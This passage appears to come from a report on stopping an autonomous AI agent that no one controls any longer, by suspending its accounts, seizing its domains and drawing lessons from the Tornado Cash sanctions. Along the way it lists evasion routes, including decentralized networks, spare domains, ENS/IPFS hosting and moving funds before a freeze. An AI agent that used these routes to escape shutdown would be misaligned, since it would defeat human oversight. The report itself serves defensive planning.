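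According to X, the limit doesn't apply to enterprise customers. If an enterprise plan cost the $50,000 a month that X allegedly asked Eliza Labs to pay, it would come to about $1,667 a day, roughly 70 times the example agent's total spending. Duong (2026) writes in *X replaces its $200 entry-level API plan with a pay-per-use model* that X aims the cheaper plan at hobbyists, prototypes and small early products, and still requires an enterprise plan for commercial use. An agent that uses the cheaper plan to sell services or promote its token may therefore be breaking X's terms.

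In July X went further and removed 42,000 accounts that were using chatbots to reply automatically. Search Engine Journal's *X Live-Tweets Its Fight Against Chatbot Spam In Real-Time* quotes Bier as saying that using AI to engage with people "without a human in the loop" goes against the company's mission. Most of the accounts were posting about AI to build a following and attract paid promotions. *X removes 42,000 AI chatbot accounts and narrates the sweep live* (Fernandez, 2026) dates the Search Engine Journal report to 26 July.

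Removing accounts didn't always stop their operators. Bier said one spammer had changed methods 40 times in about six months. An irrevocable agent would find it harder to keep switching like this because its followers need to recognise it, whereas a spammer can use any name. If the agent announces a new account, the responder can read the announcement too, as with a new wallet address. The agent could sign the announcement with its old wallet key to prove that the account is genuine, but the signature would also give the responder good evidence that the agent is evading a suspension.

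None of the public cases seems to involve an agent whose maker had truly given up control. The cases show that X is able and willing to remove automated accounts in large numbers, but it has done so mainly because of spam. An agent that posts twice an hour and never bothers strangers might not attract its attention.

### Moving to Farcaster, Bluesky or Nostr

An agent that loses its X account could move to a decentralized social network, where no single company fully controls accounts. Several companies or volunteers can still remove its posts or hide them from most readers.

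| Network | Where posts are stored | Who can remove or hide an account | Approximate audience |
|---|---|---|---|
| Farcaster | Nodes that each keep a copy | Each app can hide it. Nodes can drop old posts if nobody pays for storage | Probably tens of thousands of people a day |
| Bluesky | A host the user chooses, usually Bluesky itself | The host can remove it. Bluesky can hide it in its own app, whoever the host is | More than 40 million registered accounts in late 2025, according to Bluesky |
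| Nostr | Relays, which are servers that store and pass on posts | Each relay can delete its copy or refuse new posts. Each app can hide it | Probably tens of thousands of people a day |

Farcaster records account ownership on a blockchain, so an agent can control its account with a private key, much as it controls its wallet. The record may also name a recovery address, whose holder can transfer the account to someone else. The company behind the main app has often held the recovery address for people who signed up there. A responder should look up this address first, since its holder may have more power over the account than the agent's maker does. If the agent has removed the recovery address or controls it, the responder can still ask the company to hide the account in the main app, where most readers would otherwise see it.

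Bluesky stores each account on a host, and users can move their accounts to another host or run their own. If the agent uses Bluesky's own host, the company can remove the account. If the agent uses another host, Bluesky can still hide the account from everyone who uses the Bluesky app. That is nearly the whole audience, although other apps may continue to show the account.

Nostr is the hardest of the three. It has no accounts in the usual sense, only private keys that sign posts, so nobody can reset a password or suspend a user everywhere. The agent sends each post to several relays, and if one relay refuses it, readers can get it from another. Users often publish a list of their relays so that others can find their posts, and a responder can use that list to identify which operators to contact. Nostr apps also commonly let readers send small bitcoin tips, so an agent there would have a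 source of income that no stablecoin issuer could freeze.

The main drawback of all three is their small audience. X has claimed more than 500 million monthly users. Bluesky's figure counts registered accounts, including many people who have since left, so the gap is larger than it looks. According to Law Commentary, Eliza Labs argued that Bluesky and Meta's Threads didn't have enough users to compete with X at scale. Eliza Labs had a reason to stress this, since it was trying to prove that X had a monopoly. Kaito's choice of YouTube and TikTok also suggests that the smaller networks don't have enough users, but the companies that own YouTube and TikTok can refuse an agent just as X can.

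### How much of the audience would follow?

Research on people who lost their accounts suggests that they usually lose much of their audience when they move to another site. *Do Platform Migrations Compromise Content Moderation?* (Horta Ribeiro et al., 2021) examines two Reddit communities, r/The_Donald and r/Incels, that moved to their own websites after Reddit acted against them. Both had fewer posts, active users and newcomers after the move. *Deplatforming the Far-right* (Rauchfleisch and Kaiser, 2021) found that far-right channels removed from YouTube could not make up for their lost reach on the video site BitChute.

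The people who do move may become more active. Ali and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding the Effect of Deplatforming on Social Networks*, studied users who moved to Gab after being banned from Twitter or Reddit, and found that they posted more often and more abusively, though their potential audience was smaller. Similarly, a suspended agent might have fewer followers, but those who remain might send it more money.

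It therefore helps to ask how much of its audience the agent can afford to lose. If it spends c dollars a day and earned y dollars a day through X, the share of that income it has to keep in order to cover its costs is

s = c / y

The example agent spends $24 a day. If it earned $30 a day through X, it would have to keep 80 percent of that income, which the studies suggest would be difficult. If it earned $240 a day, it would need to keep only 10 percent. With $6,000 in its wallet and $3 a day still coming in, it could continue for about 286 days.

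These studies are an uncertain guide to agents. Members of the banned communities wanted to talk to one another, while many of an agent's followers may only be interested in its token. They might forget the agent as soon as it disappears from their feed, or follow it anywhere as long as they can make money. Crypto traders already use Farcaster and Telegram, so moving may be easier for them than it was for Reddit users. An agent can also post on several networks at once with little extra work, and news of its suspension might bring it attention. Its income may come from a few rich supporters, in which case the number of followers matters very little.

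A suspension probably removes most of an agent's income if the agent depends on a steady supply of new buyers, but an agent with a few loyal backers may lose little. A responder can often tell which kind of agent it is by counting the addresses that pay it.

### The five questions for a social media platform

1. Can the provider act? X can suspend any account, whoever holds the password, and needs only the account's name. On Bluesky, the host and the main app can each act. On Farcaster and Nostr, the apps can hide an account, but removing every copy of its posts would take the cooperation of many operators.

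2. Will it? X has shown that it will act against automated accounts, especially spam. A responder has the best chance with evidence of a specific violation, such as fraud, AI-written replies without approval, or a missing label or operator. X may have approved the agent's replies itself, so it is worth asking. Some Nostr relays promise not to judge what they carry.

3. How fast? Bier said in July 2026 that X blocks new spam methods within 12 to 18 hours. That describes a team already working on a large attack, and a report about one account may wait much longer. The suspension also has to last. One user whom X had wrongly flagged as a spammer got his account back about 12 hours after asking for a review, while Eliza Labs waited six months.

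4. What substitute exists? The agent can open an account on another network for little or nothing, but it can't take its audience with it. A new account on X would reach the same public, though X forbids accounts created to evade a suspension. The simplest substitute is a supporter who posts the agent's words by hand from a personal account. X could easily mistake those posts for the supporter's own.

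5. Who else is harmed? Suspending one account mainly affects its followers, including customers waiting for something they have paid for. Scammers may also set up fake accounts in the agent's name, and buyers can no longer check the real one. Ending a developer's API access is much more disruptive because it silences every account that uses the developer's app. Any suspension can also make evidence harder to find. X requires developers to delete their copies of suspended content within 24 hours, so a responder should save the agent's posts, and ask X to preserve its own records, before requesting the suspension.

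## Taking down its domains and websites

An agent without social media accounts can still take orders through its own website. Customers reach the site through a domain name, and several companies must provide services for it to load.

### From a web address to a page

Suppose an agent sells translations at example.com. When a customer opens that address:

1. The browser asks a resolver, a look-up service that the customer's internet provider usually runs, for the site's network address.
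2. The resolver asks the registry, the company that keeps the master list of names with the same ending. For .com this is Verisign. The registry replies with the domain's name servers.
3. The name servers give the network address. It often belongs to a content-delivery network (CDN) such as Cloudflare, which passes requests on to the real host.
4. The browser connects, and the server sends a certificate, a signed file showing that it really represents example.com. Without a valid certificate, the browser displays a warning.
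5. The host sends the page.

The agent or its helper bought the name from a registrar, which tells the registry which name servers to list.

| Company | What it can do | What the agent can do next |
|---|---|---|
| Registrar | Suspend the name | Buy another name |
| Registry | Suspend the name, even if the registrar refuses | Buy a name with another ending |
| Host | Switch off the site | Move the site and keep the name |
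| CDN | Stop passing on requests | Point the name at the host or at another CDN |
| Certificate issuer | Revoke the certificate or refuse a new one | Get one from another issuer, often free |

Losing its domain name usually does an agent the most damage, because it then has to tell every customer about a new one. If it loses only its host, it can put a copy of the site elsewhere, and customers may never notice.

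Suspending a domain can also cut off the agent's email if its mailbox uses that domain. The agent then stops receiving the codes it needs to reset passwords on other services. Whoever takes over the domain could receive those codes instead, so police with the right legal authority might gain control of several accounts at once.

CDNs are useful mainly because they have information about the real host and the customer. *Assessing the Aftermath* (Vu, Kristoff and colleagues, 2025), a study of police action against illegal websites, mentions a 2018 arrest that began with the suspect's Cloudflare account.

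### Abuse reports, court orders and seizures

Domain companies have only five ways to act on a name, according to CircleID (2023), which calls action at this level generally blunt. In broad terms, they can:

- lock the name, so that the holder can't change its settings or move it to another registrar
- suspend it, so that the website and email stop working
- redirect it to another server, such as one showing a police notice
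- transfer it to somebody else
- delete it, after which anyone can register it again, including the agent

A responder will usually want both a suspension and a lock. Otherwise, the agent might move the domain to another registrar and start using it again.

The simplest way to take down a domain is to report it for abuse. ICANN, the non-profit that coordinates domain names, has contracts with registrars and with the registries of generic endings such as .com and .top. Since 5 April 2024, amended contracts have required registrars and most of these registries to act promptly when they have good evidence of "DNS abuse". ICANN's *Advisory* on the amendments limits this term to malware, botnets, phishing, pharming (secretly redirecting people to a false site), and spam that delivers any of these.

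An agent that imitates a bank's login page clearly falls under the definition. An agent that sells a worthless token under its own name probably doesn't, and neither does one whose only problem is that nobody can stop it. Registrars must also investigate reports of other illegal activity, but the new duty to stop or disrupt abuse doesn't cover that activity. Country-code domains, including .ai and .io, are outside these contracts.

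The holder's contact details may provide other grounds for taking down a domain. Registrars have to verify them, and ICANN's standard contract lets a registrar suspend a name if the holder deliberately gave false details. As with an exchange account, an agent can't honestly register a domain in its own name, but it can answer a verification email if it has its own mailbox.

ICANN sets no deadline but gives examples of reasonable response times. In one, a registrar suspends a five-day-old domain name used for bank phishing within two business days of the report. In another, a registry redirects domain names linked to a botnet within six hours of confirming the police's evidence. In a third, an attacker has put a phishing page on an established company's site, so the registrar contacts the company within three business days and leaves the domain name active.

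A good report contains the full web address, a screenshot and an explanation of the deception. The registrar has to confirm receipt, and the responder should keep the confirmation in case they need to complain to ICANN.

These duties seem to have had some effect. SIDN's *ICANN’s anti-abuse measures look to be having the desired effect* reports that the share of abuse reports leading to action rose from 84 to 94 percent by the end of 2024. ICANN also took enforcement action against the registry for .top, which had a long history of abuse. Verisign used to have no duty to respond to abuse reports about .com names, but webhosting.today reports that Verisign's updated contract requires it to act on good evidence.

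Registrars and registries may still be slow to act. DNS Research Federation's *Are DNS Abuse Mitigation Efforts Keeping Up?* (2025) examined their actions from September 2024 to March 2025 and found that they got faster only gradually. ICANN has since begun publishing how long each reported name stays reachable, according to CADE's *ICANN adds uptime tracking to Domain Metrica*. ICANN measures the time between the first and last successful look-ups, so a name that its holder abandoned could look like one that a registrar suspended.

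For harm outside ICANN's definition, a responder may need a court order. A US court can order Verisign to suspend or transfer a .com name even if the registrar and the holder are abroad. There seem to be no published figures for how long this usually takes. Courts can issue urgent orders within days, sometimes without notifying the other side, but an ordinary case can take months. In a criminal case, police can ask a judge for a seizure warrant.

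### What happened to 62 seized domains

The best evidence on seizures is about booters, which are websites that sell DDoS attacks. These attacks flood a target with traffic until it stops working. Like an agent that sells services, booters need customers to find their web addresses, and many take payment in crypto.

The FBI seized 49 domains belonging to the 48 largest booters on 14 December 2022, and 13 more domains on 5 May 2023. US companies, including Cloudflare and the registrar Namecheap, helped redirect the domains to a police notice hosted by Vu and colleagues. This let the researchers log every visit to the seized domains until the end of July 2023. About 1.8 million of those visits appeared to come from people. For earlier traffic and for new domains, the researchers used estimates from the analytics company Similarweb. They found the new domains by watching the booters' Telegram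 channels, and measured attacks with four datasets.

| | December 2022 | May 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Booters seized | 48 | 11, of which 9 for the second time |
| Booters that returned | 25 | 11 |
| Median time from seizure to return | 19 hours | 42 hours |
| Median time from registering a new name to reopening | 8 hours | 2 hours |
| Seized domains with a US registrar | 88% | 69% |
| Attacks worldwide | 20 to 40% fewer, for at most about six weeks | No clear change |

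After the first seizures, about three-quarters of the new names were nearly identical to the old ones, with a different ending. Some operators had bought spare names in advance. *DDoS Hide & Seek* (2019), a study of an earlier FBI operation, describes a booter whose operator registered a second name six months before losing the first. Within three days of the seizure, the new site was among the world's million most visited, and old customer accounts still worked there.

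The returning booters had far fewer visitors. The seized domains had received 20,000 to 25,000 visits a day in total, while their replacements settled at about 5,000. Vu and colleagues put the fall at 80 to 90 percent, although these rounded figures imply 75 to 80 percent. The earlier total also includes the 23 booters that never came back. Average visits per booter fell by roughly 50 to 60 percent. The fall for a returning site depends on how popular it was before, so anything from half to 90 percent seems possible.

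The second round of seizures had a smaller effect. Visits to the first set of replacement domains fell by 70 percent but recovered after about two weeks. The domains that booters adopted after May 2023 never attracted many visitors, and by the end of the study all the domains together received about 4,000 visits a day. The researchers suggest that some registrations had expired and that customers had grown wary or missed the announcements. Responders may have to suspend an agent's next domain too, but these results give no reason to expect the second suspension to do more damage than the first.

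The recovery in attacks is less relevant to an agent. Customers could still buy attacks because the two largest surviving booters, which claimed more than half of all attacks, escaped both operations, and new small ones opened. A responder trying to stop one agent doesn't need to keep its customers from buying translations elsewhere. The first seizures may also have achieved less than the 20 to 40 percent drop suggests, because attacks often decline around Christmas.

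Fear of arrest probably kept some booters closed. Police charged six people in the United States in December 2022, and one booter's operator wrote the next day that the income was "risky and unsustainable". An agent has no such reason to give up, but it may have more trouble than a person getting back online, especially if the only supplier it can buy domains from has also stopped serving it.

Police had seized another 53 domains by April 2026, according to The Hacker News (2026). In *Taking Down Booters* (2025), a Light Blue Touchpaper blog post about the study, the researchers argue that the aim should be to keep the market unstable, since any single action is unlikely to end it.

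Data collection for the study ended in August 2023 because the registrations of the seized domains had lapsed. Somebody else may be able to buy a lapsed domain, so a responder should make sure that whoever holds a seized domain keeps renewing it.

### Names and files that no company can delete

An agent can avoid registrars by using the Ethereum Name Service (ENS), which records names ending in .eth in smart contracts. *The Cloud Strikes Back* (Balduf, Keizer and colleagues, 2023) explains that a name's owner can link it to a wallet address or a file. The owner controls the name with a private key, so no registrar can suspend it. The name expires unless somebody pays a yearly fee, but a supporter can pay it for the agent.

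The file is often on IPFS, a network of computers that share files directly with one another. IPFS identifies each file by its contents:

CID(d) = h(d)

Here d is the file and h is a hash function, which turns any data into a short fingerprint. Changing the file changes its identifier, so nobody can replace a page without visitors' software detecting it. To open the page, the software looks up which computers on the network have a copy and downloads it from one of them.

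No single company can delete every copy, but the file disappears once nobody keeps one. Balduf and colleagues saw most identifiers in network traffic on only one to three days. To keep its site online, an agent therefore usually needs a pinning service, which keeps files available for a fee. Arweave, another storage network, takes one payment in advance for storage that should last indefinitely, so a responder can't rely on the agent missing a payment.

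Websites on these networks can display text and run code in the visitor's browser, but they can't run the agent's own program. An agent that sells translations, for example, still needs a server to receive the text and call its model. Decentralized storage is much more useful for a site that only helps visitors trade with a smart contract.

Some malware reads its operators' current server address from a blockchain, so a responder should check whether an agent publishes its new address there too.

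### What a responder can still block

Ordinary browsers can't open .eth names because these aren't part of ICANN's system. Domain Name Wire (2026) notes that people generally need a plugin or a special browser, though they can also add ".limo" to the end of the name. The suffix takes them to eth.limo, a gateway that fetches the site and delivers it like any other web page. The gateway also serves files from Arweave and a similar network called Swarm, according to COINTURK NEWS.

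eth.limo itself depends on a registrar. In April 2026 an attacker pretended to be a member of its team and persuaded the registrar, easyDNS, to start an account recovery. ForkLog's *Eth.limo Regains Domain Control After easyDNS Breach* (2026) reports that the attacker then changed the domain's name servers, and that the gateway serves about 2 million .eth sites. Many resolvers rejected the attacker's answers because they lacked valid signatures, and showed visitors an error instead. eth.limo (2026) believes the attacker never obtained a valid certificate either.

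A court could presumably order easyDNS to suspend eth.limo, but this would make every site that relies on it harder to reach. A responder should instead ask the gateway to block only the agent's name. Gateways can do this; ProbeLab, which measures IPFS, counted blocked requests separately at two large ones, ipfs.io and dweb.link.

The available figures suggest that many readers rely on gateways, though nobody seems to have measured what share would lose access without them. *Design and Evaluation of IPFS* (2022) found that a single ipfs.io server in the United States handled 7.1 million requests from about 101,000 users in one day.

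There are now fewer large gateways to contact. Cloudflare (2024) announced that it would send its gateway's visitors to ipfs.io or dweb.link, both of which closed on 21 September 2026. By late November, ProbeLab was testing only two public gateways of the usual kind. One returned content for 94 percent of test requests. The other did so for 63 percent, mostly because it limited how many requests it accepted.

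A newer service, inbrowser.link, received 18.2 million requests on 26 November, including some from bots. It installs a small program in the visitor's browser that fetches files. The service's operator doesn't deliver the files, so it may be harder to block a file through the operator.

The responder can also try to get the copies deleted. A pinning service can delete its copy, and the site is gone if nobody else has the file. Infura, a well-known provider, closed its whole IPFS service on 15 August 2026. Filecoin's *Infura's IPFS Service is Shutting Down August 15, 2026* (2026) warned that links through Infura's gateways would stop working even for customers who had moved their files.

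The responder can find other copies by asking IPFS which computers offer the file, then report those computers' network addresses to the hosting companies. Balduf and colleagues found that 82 percent of the addresses offering files linked from ENS belonged to cloud companies. Removing cloud copies wouldn't always be enough, because about 77 percent of IPFS files in general had at least one copy outside the cloud. Many of those copies were on home computers, which may be switched off when a visitor wants the page. These figures date from 2023.

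Browser makers can show a warning before a dangerous site opens, and search engines can leave it out of their results. Britain's National Crime Agency sent Google at least 25 removal requests between April and August 2024, and Vu and colleagues report that booters have almost disappeared from search engines. Removal from search results works on new customers, but existing ones may have saved the address.

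### Which agents need a website?

An agent that trades on a decentralized exchange sends its transactions straight to a blockchain and needs no website. Tornado Cash's contracts kept running after it lost its website. tee_hee worked through its X account, and Fortune Cat apparently earned tips on Dev.to. Suspending Dev.to's domain to stop Fortune Cat would also take every other writer's posts offline, so a registrar would be the wrong company to ask.

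An agent that sells services usually needs a website. x402 payments begin with a request to a web server, so the customer has to know the server's address. The agent could give out an IP address instead of a domain name, but the IP address changes whenever the agent moves to another host, and people may not trust it.

The customer may also be another program, and announcing a new domain won't redirect it. In the booter study, one customer's software kept sending requests to a seized site, apparently for months. If an agent sells mainly to other agents, its sales may recover more slowly than a booter's did.

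The agent's runway in days after losing its domain is

R = S / (c − t − k × w)

where S and c are its savings and daily cost, as before, t is its daily income from trading, w is its daily income through the website before the suspension, and k is the share of that income that returns under a new name.

The table again uses costs of $24 a day and assumes that the agent has $600 left after a stablecoin freeze. The two values of k come from the range in the booter study, assuming that sales fall as much as visits.

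| Daily income before the suspension | Runway if 15% returns | Runway if 45% returns |
|---|---|---|
| $30 through the website | 31 days | 57 days |
| $15 through the website, $15 from trading | 89 days | 267 days |
| $30 from trading | No end date | No end date |

The seller lasts one or two months, and the trader isn't affected. With $6,000 in savings, the seller would last at least ten months, so a suspension works best after a freeze has taken most of the agent's money. Sales may also fall less than visits if loyal customers follow the agent and only casual visitors leave.

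### The five questions for a domain

1. Can the provider act? A registrar or registry can suspend an ordinary domain without access to the agent's server or keys. Nobody can do this to a .eth name, but gateways, pinning services and search engines can each make the site harder to reach. If the agent uses part of somebody else's domain, as some programs on Akash do, the responder should ask the host, because registrars and registries can act only on the whole name.

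2. Will it? Registrars under contract with ICANN have to act on good evidence of phishing or malware. For other harm, a responder should expect to need a court order. The registrar's customer may be a reseller such as Conway, which may be quicker to act because it knows which agent bought the name.

3. How fast? Two or three business days is a reasonable expectation for a clear case of phishing, and a court order may take much longer. After a suspension, some visitors may still reach the site for a day or two, because resolvers keep copies of earlier answers.

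4. What substitute exists? A new domain costs a few dollars and takes minutes to buy. Half of the booters that returned after the first seizures did so within 19 hours. The agent can't replace its old customers as quickly, and the responder can report the new name as soon as the agent announces it.

5. Who else is harmed? Suspending a domain that only the agent uses affects its customers and anyone who writes to its mailbox. Suspending a shared domain can take down many unrelated sites, and the agent may even be using an innocent company's site without permission. In that case, the responder should ask the company or its host to remove the agent's pages.

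## What happened when Tornado Cash was sanctioned

On 8 August 2022, the US Treasury's sanctions office, OFAC, added Tornado Cash to its sanctions list, which barred Americans from dealing with it. That month, many of the kinds of company described so far began refusing to serve it. Tornado Cash is a mixer that runs as a set of smart contracts on Ethereum and several other blockchains. No one could shut it down, because in 2020 its developers had given up the power to change the contracts.

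The Treasury alleged that criminals had used the mixer to launder $7 billion, including at least $455 million stolen for North Korea, according to Ledger Insights' *NY Fed paper*. The $7 billion appears to be the value of everything that passed through the mixer, lawful or not.

### How the mixer works

Cristodaro, Kraner and Tessone (2025), in *The Impact of Sanctions on decentralised Privacy Tools*, explain how Tornado Cash breaks the public trail of payments:

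1. The user chooses a pool that accepts one fixed amount, such as 1 ether. The user's software invents a secret number and sends the pool the ether along with a hash of the secret.
2. The contract adds the hash to its list of deposits.
3. Later, the software creates a zero-knowledge proof that the user knows the secret behind one of the hashes, without revealing which one.
4. The contract checks the proof and pays 1 ether to a new address.

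If the pool holds N deposits, someone guessing which deposit a withdrawal came from has a 1 in N chance of being right. The mixer therefore becomes less useful as people leave.

A new address has no ether to pay the transaction fee, so the user can send the proof to a relayer, who submits the withdrawal and keeps a small share of it. Users pay all the costs, so the contracts need no funding of their own.

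### Who refused to serve it

| Chokepoint | What happened | What users could still do |
|---|---|---|
| Circle | It froze about 75,000 USDC in the listed contracts | Use the ether pools |
| GitHub, a service for sharing code | It removed the project's code and suspended its developers' accounts | Download one of the many other copies |
| Node-access providers | Alchemy and Infura refused users linked to the mixer | Use another provider or run a node |
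| Website | It went offline | Open a copy of the site elsewhere |
| Relayers | OFAC listed addresses belonging to the relayer service | Find another relayer or pay the fee themselves |
| Exchanges | Some blocked transactions involving the listed addresses | Use an exchange that didn't |
| Block builders | Many left the mixer's transactions out | Wait for a builder that didn't |

Circle froze deposits in Tornado Cash within about a day, but they were worth only about 0.02 percent as much as the ether pools, which held more than 200,000 ether (roughly $350 million at the time). Some of the frozen deposits belonged to people who had done nothing wrong. Tether didn't freeze the contracts and said that no authority had asked it to.

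GitHub put the code back in September, after the Treasury explained that publishing it was legal. The refusals by Alchemy and Infura, described in The Block's *At least 23% of Ethereum blocks are complying with US sanctions*, applied to accounts linked to the mixer as well as to its contracts. Blocking linked accounts caused problems for people who hadn't chosen to use the mixer. Soon after the sanctions, somebody sent small amounts of ether through Tornado Cash to celebrities' public wallets, and some crypto services blocked wallets that had received such payments.

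The sanctions list gave every company the same addresses on the same day and exposed companies under US jurisdiction to penalties, which a responder can't easily do by sending letters. Even so, each company could restrict only the use of the mixer that went through its own service, and none could shut down the contracts.

### How far use fell

*Regulating Decentralized Systems* (Brownworth, Durfee and colleagues, 2024), from the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, provides the most detailed measurements. It compares weekly use of the ether pools from January 2020 until the sanctions with weekly use from then until December 2023. The last two rows are based on its estimates.

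| Weekly average on Ethereum | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deposits | 1,184 | 307 | −74% |
| Withdrawals | 1,093 | 341 | −69% |
| New depositing addresses | 297 | 70 | −76% |
| New withdrawing addresses | 439 | 163 | −63% |

Cristodaro and colleagues report that transactions fell by more than 90 percent within a month on Ethereum, BNB Smart Chain and Polygon, a steeper drop than these averages suggest. Weekly counts on Ethereum then settled in the low hundreds until the data ended in June 2025. A year after the sanctions, people were still using the mixer, at perhaps a quarter of the earlier rate.

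The 90 percent figure may start from too high a baseline. Cristodaro and colleagues say that Ethereum averaged more than 3,800 deposits a week before the sanctions. At that rate, there would have been more than 500,000 deposits in the 136 weeks from January 2020, but they count only about 202,000 in the mixer's whole history. The 3,800 looks more like the total for a busy week than an average, and the New York figures fit the overall count much better.

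The two studies also disagree about the money left in the pools. Cristodaro and colleagues write that the Ethereum pools lost over two-thirds of their value within 18 months and kept shrinking. Brownworth and colleagues found that money returned during 2023 after an initial rush to withdraw, and that average balances were higher after the sanctions than before in every pool except the one for deposits of 100 ether.

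Cristodaro and colleagues' deposit and withdrawal counts support the New York study. Deposits minus withdrawals in each pool, multiplied by the pool's fixed deposit size, add up to about 148,000 ether in June 2025, down roughly a quarter from 200,000. The sanctions drove away most of the traffic, but people willing to take the legal risk could still hide their ether among a large amount of other people's.

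It's hard to say which refusal did the most damage, because everything happened at nearly the same time and there was no similar unsanctioned mixer for comparison. Brownworth and colleagues point to the missing website and the exchanges' blocks. Cristodaro and colleagues add warnings in popular wallets, refusals by node-access providers and the mixer's bad reputation. Use also fell on BNB Smart Chain and Polygon, which have weaker ties to US companies than Ethereum does. This may be because the same wallets, with the same filters, work on all three networks.

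### The blocks that left its transactions out

It is harder to count how often block builders refused Tornado Cash transactions than to count the transactions themselves. Ethereum adds about 50,000 blocks a week, and after the sanctions the mixer had only about 650 deposits and withdrawals in a week, so nearly 99 percent of blocks would have contained none even if every builder had been willing to include them.

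Researchers therefore mostly counted blocks that came through relays with a sanctions filter. These relays pass finished blocks from builders to the validators who propose them, and are separate from the mixer's relayers. *Ethereum's Proposer-Builder Separation* (Heimbach, Kiffer and colleagues, 2023) gives the filtered relays' share of blocks made by specialised builders. *Over 51% of blocks validated on the Ethereum chain are censored*, from Web3 Is Going Just Great, gives a share of all blocks.

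| Date | What the figure counts | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Autumn 2022, early count by The Block | All blocks | At least 23% |
| 14 October 2022, from Web3 Is Going Just Great | All blocks in the previous 24 hours | More than 51% |
| Autumn 2022, from Heimbach and colleagues | Builder-made blocks | More than 80% |
| End of March 2023, from Heimbach and colleagues | Builder-made blocks | Just over 45% |

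The early figures probably differ so much because few validators used specialised builders at first. Passing 51 percent worried many Ethereum users. In Haig's *More Than Half of Ethereum Network is Excluding U.S.-Sanctioned Wallets*, Martin Köppelmann, co-founder of the crypto company Gnosis, calls it a "sad milestone in censorship". But the validators that excluded the mixer's transactions still accepted other validators' blocks, so those transactions were only delayed.

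Heimbach and colleagues cite an early estimate that sanctioned transactions waited 68 percent longer than others on average. The earlier formula for Ethereum's waiting time gives the same increase, only about 8 seconds, if about 40 percent of blocks exclude a transaction.

The filters also let some sanctioned transactions through at every relay that Heimbach and colleagues studied, although only 0.21 percent of blocks from Flashbots, the largest relay, contained any. Most of the gaps followed changes to the sanctions list. Flashbots took two days to add the addresses that OFAC listed on 8 November 2022, and by 1 May 2023 it still hadn't added OFAC's changes of 1 February. *SoK* (2022), a survey of ways to limit the profits from reordering transactions, also found that none of the relays with filters adopted the November changes promptly.

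On 17 August 2023, a federal court in Texas ruled that OFAC could sanction smart contracts. Many more builders began refusing Tornado Cash transactions that month, and by the end of August, builders responsible for 89 percent of blocks were excluding them, according to Brownworth and colleagues. Titan Builder, which made 10.6 percent of Ethereum's blocks that year, handled almost all the Tornado Cash transactions that still went through large builders.

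Brownworth and colleagues think the ruling changed the builders' minds by making the law clearer. This is plausible, but the timing fits equally well with the charges US prosecutors announced against two of the mixer's founders on 23 August.

They also conclude that Ethereum's resistance to censorship is fragile, because so much depended on Titan. But with 89 percent of blocks excluding Tornado Cash transactions, the average wait would still be under two minutes. If Titan had also stopped accepting them, and small builders and independent validators had included them in only one block out of 20, the average wait would have been four minutes, which would inconvenience someone withdrawing money from the mixer but not stop them.

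The validators who choose between finished blocks didn't change their behaviour. Liberty Street Economics' *How Censorship Resistant Are Decentralized Systems?* (2025), a post by two of the New York study's authors, reports that some validators avoided Tornado Cash transactions throughout, while the two largest kept accepting them. Blocks with these transactions paid 15 to 23 percent less in fees, so the post attributes the large validators' choice to principle. Indifference would also explain it, because a validator who never checks who built a block will sometimes accept one that contains these transactions.

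Brownworth and colleagues found that users reacted most strongly to the sanctions, followed by builders and then the validators who proposed blocks. The sanctions had no effect on the computers that merely store the ledger. This is another reason to approach the companies an agent deals with before the people who run the blockchain.

### Arrests, rulings and the delisting

Dutch police arrested Alexey Pertsev, one of the developers, in Amsterdam on 10 August 2022. In May 2024 a Dutch court convicted him of money laundering and sentenced him to five years and four months in prison, and he appealed.

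The United States charged two of Tornado Cash's founders, Roman Storm and Roman Semenov. Police arrested Storm in August 2023, and the Treasury put Semenov, who was abroad, on the sanctions list. Two years later a Manhattan jury convicted Storm of conspiring to run an unlicensed money-transmitting business but couldn't agree on whether he had also conspired to launder money or to evade sanctions. Protos' *DOJ seeks October retrial for Tornado Cash dev Roman Storm* reports that prosecutors asked in March 2026 for a second trial on those two charges, while Storm was asking the judge to overturn his conviction.

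Six users of the mixer had meanwhile sued the Treasury, with Coinbase paying for the case. They lost in Texas in August 2023, but on 26 November 2024 the Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi, held that OFAC had exceeded its powers.

The court's reasoning depended on the meaning of property. The sanctions law lets the government block property in which a foreign person has an interest. The judges held that property must be something a person can own, and that an owner can keep others from using it. Nobody could keep anyone from using the mixer's unchangeable contracts. North Korean hackers could withdraw their money despite the sanctions, which the court took as further evidence that nobody controlled the contracts.

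The Treasury took Tornado Cash off the sanctions list on 21 March 2025. Cristodaro and colleagues write in their abstract that activity then partly recovered, but their results show no recovery on any measure. Their data ends 90 days after the delisting, which is too soon to tell whether users would return. Some users may also have been waiting for the outcome of Storm's trial, which began that July.

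The Fifth Circuit's decision applies only to contracts that nobody can change, and only under one sanctions law. It doesn't prevent the Treasury from sanctioning a person who uses such a contract, or a court from ordering Circle to freeze stolen money.

An irrevocable agent would also have trouble relying on the ruling. The agent's host can keep everyone from using it by switching off the machine. The coins in the agent's wallet are also ordinary property, although it may be unclear who owns them. No court seems to have decided how the ruling applies to an agent.

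### Is an AI agent easier to stop?

Tornado Cash kept working after its deposits fell by about three-quarters because it had no bills to pay. An agent that has bills could run out of money after a similar drop in income. Suppose an agent spends $24 a day and earns $30, and its income falls by 74 percent, as the mixer's deposits did. It then earns $7.80 a day and loses $16.20. Savings of $6,000 would last about 370 days. If a stablecoin freeze had left it with only $600, that would last about 37 days.

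An agent's income might not fall that far. The mixer got worse for everyone as users left, but an agent that sells translations can serve a single customer just as well as many. The mixer's users also had reason to fear prosecution. Few people would worry about buying a translation from an agent that isn't on a sanctions list, and the Treasury is unlikely to list an agent unless it does serious harm. An agent funded by its own token is more like the mixer, because each buyer who leaves makes the token harder for the others to sell.

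The larger difference is that an agent has suppliers, such as its model provider and its host, that can stop it outright. The mixer had no such suppliers and needed only Ethereum to run. Tornado Cash is therefore good evidence about the effects of losing a website, exchanges and block builders, but almost no evidence about the effects of losing a model or a host.

On the other hand, the contracts couldn't respond to the sanctions. They stayed at the addresses on OFAC's list, so their USDC was still there when Circle froze it. An agent that read about the sanctions could have moved its money before Circle acted. A filter that takes between two days and several months to add an address would also rarely catch an agent that keeps creating new addresses.

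People did much of the work of adapting Tornado Cash to the sanctions. Volunteers kept copies of the code and the website, relayers continued to submit withdrawals, and the block builder Titan included them in blocks. An irrevocable agent might attract similar help, particularly if supporters own its token. The agent could also do some of this work itself, but only while it has a model to plan with and money to pay for replacement services.

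## Choosing the order of action and acting in time

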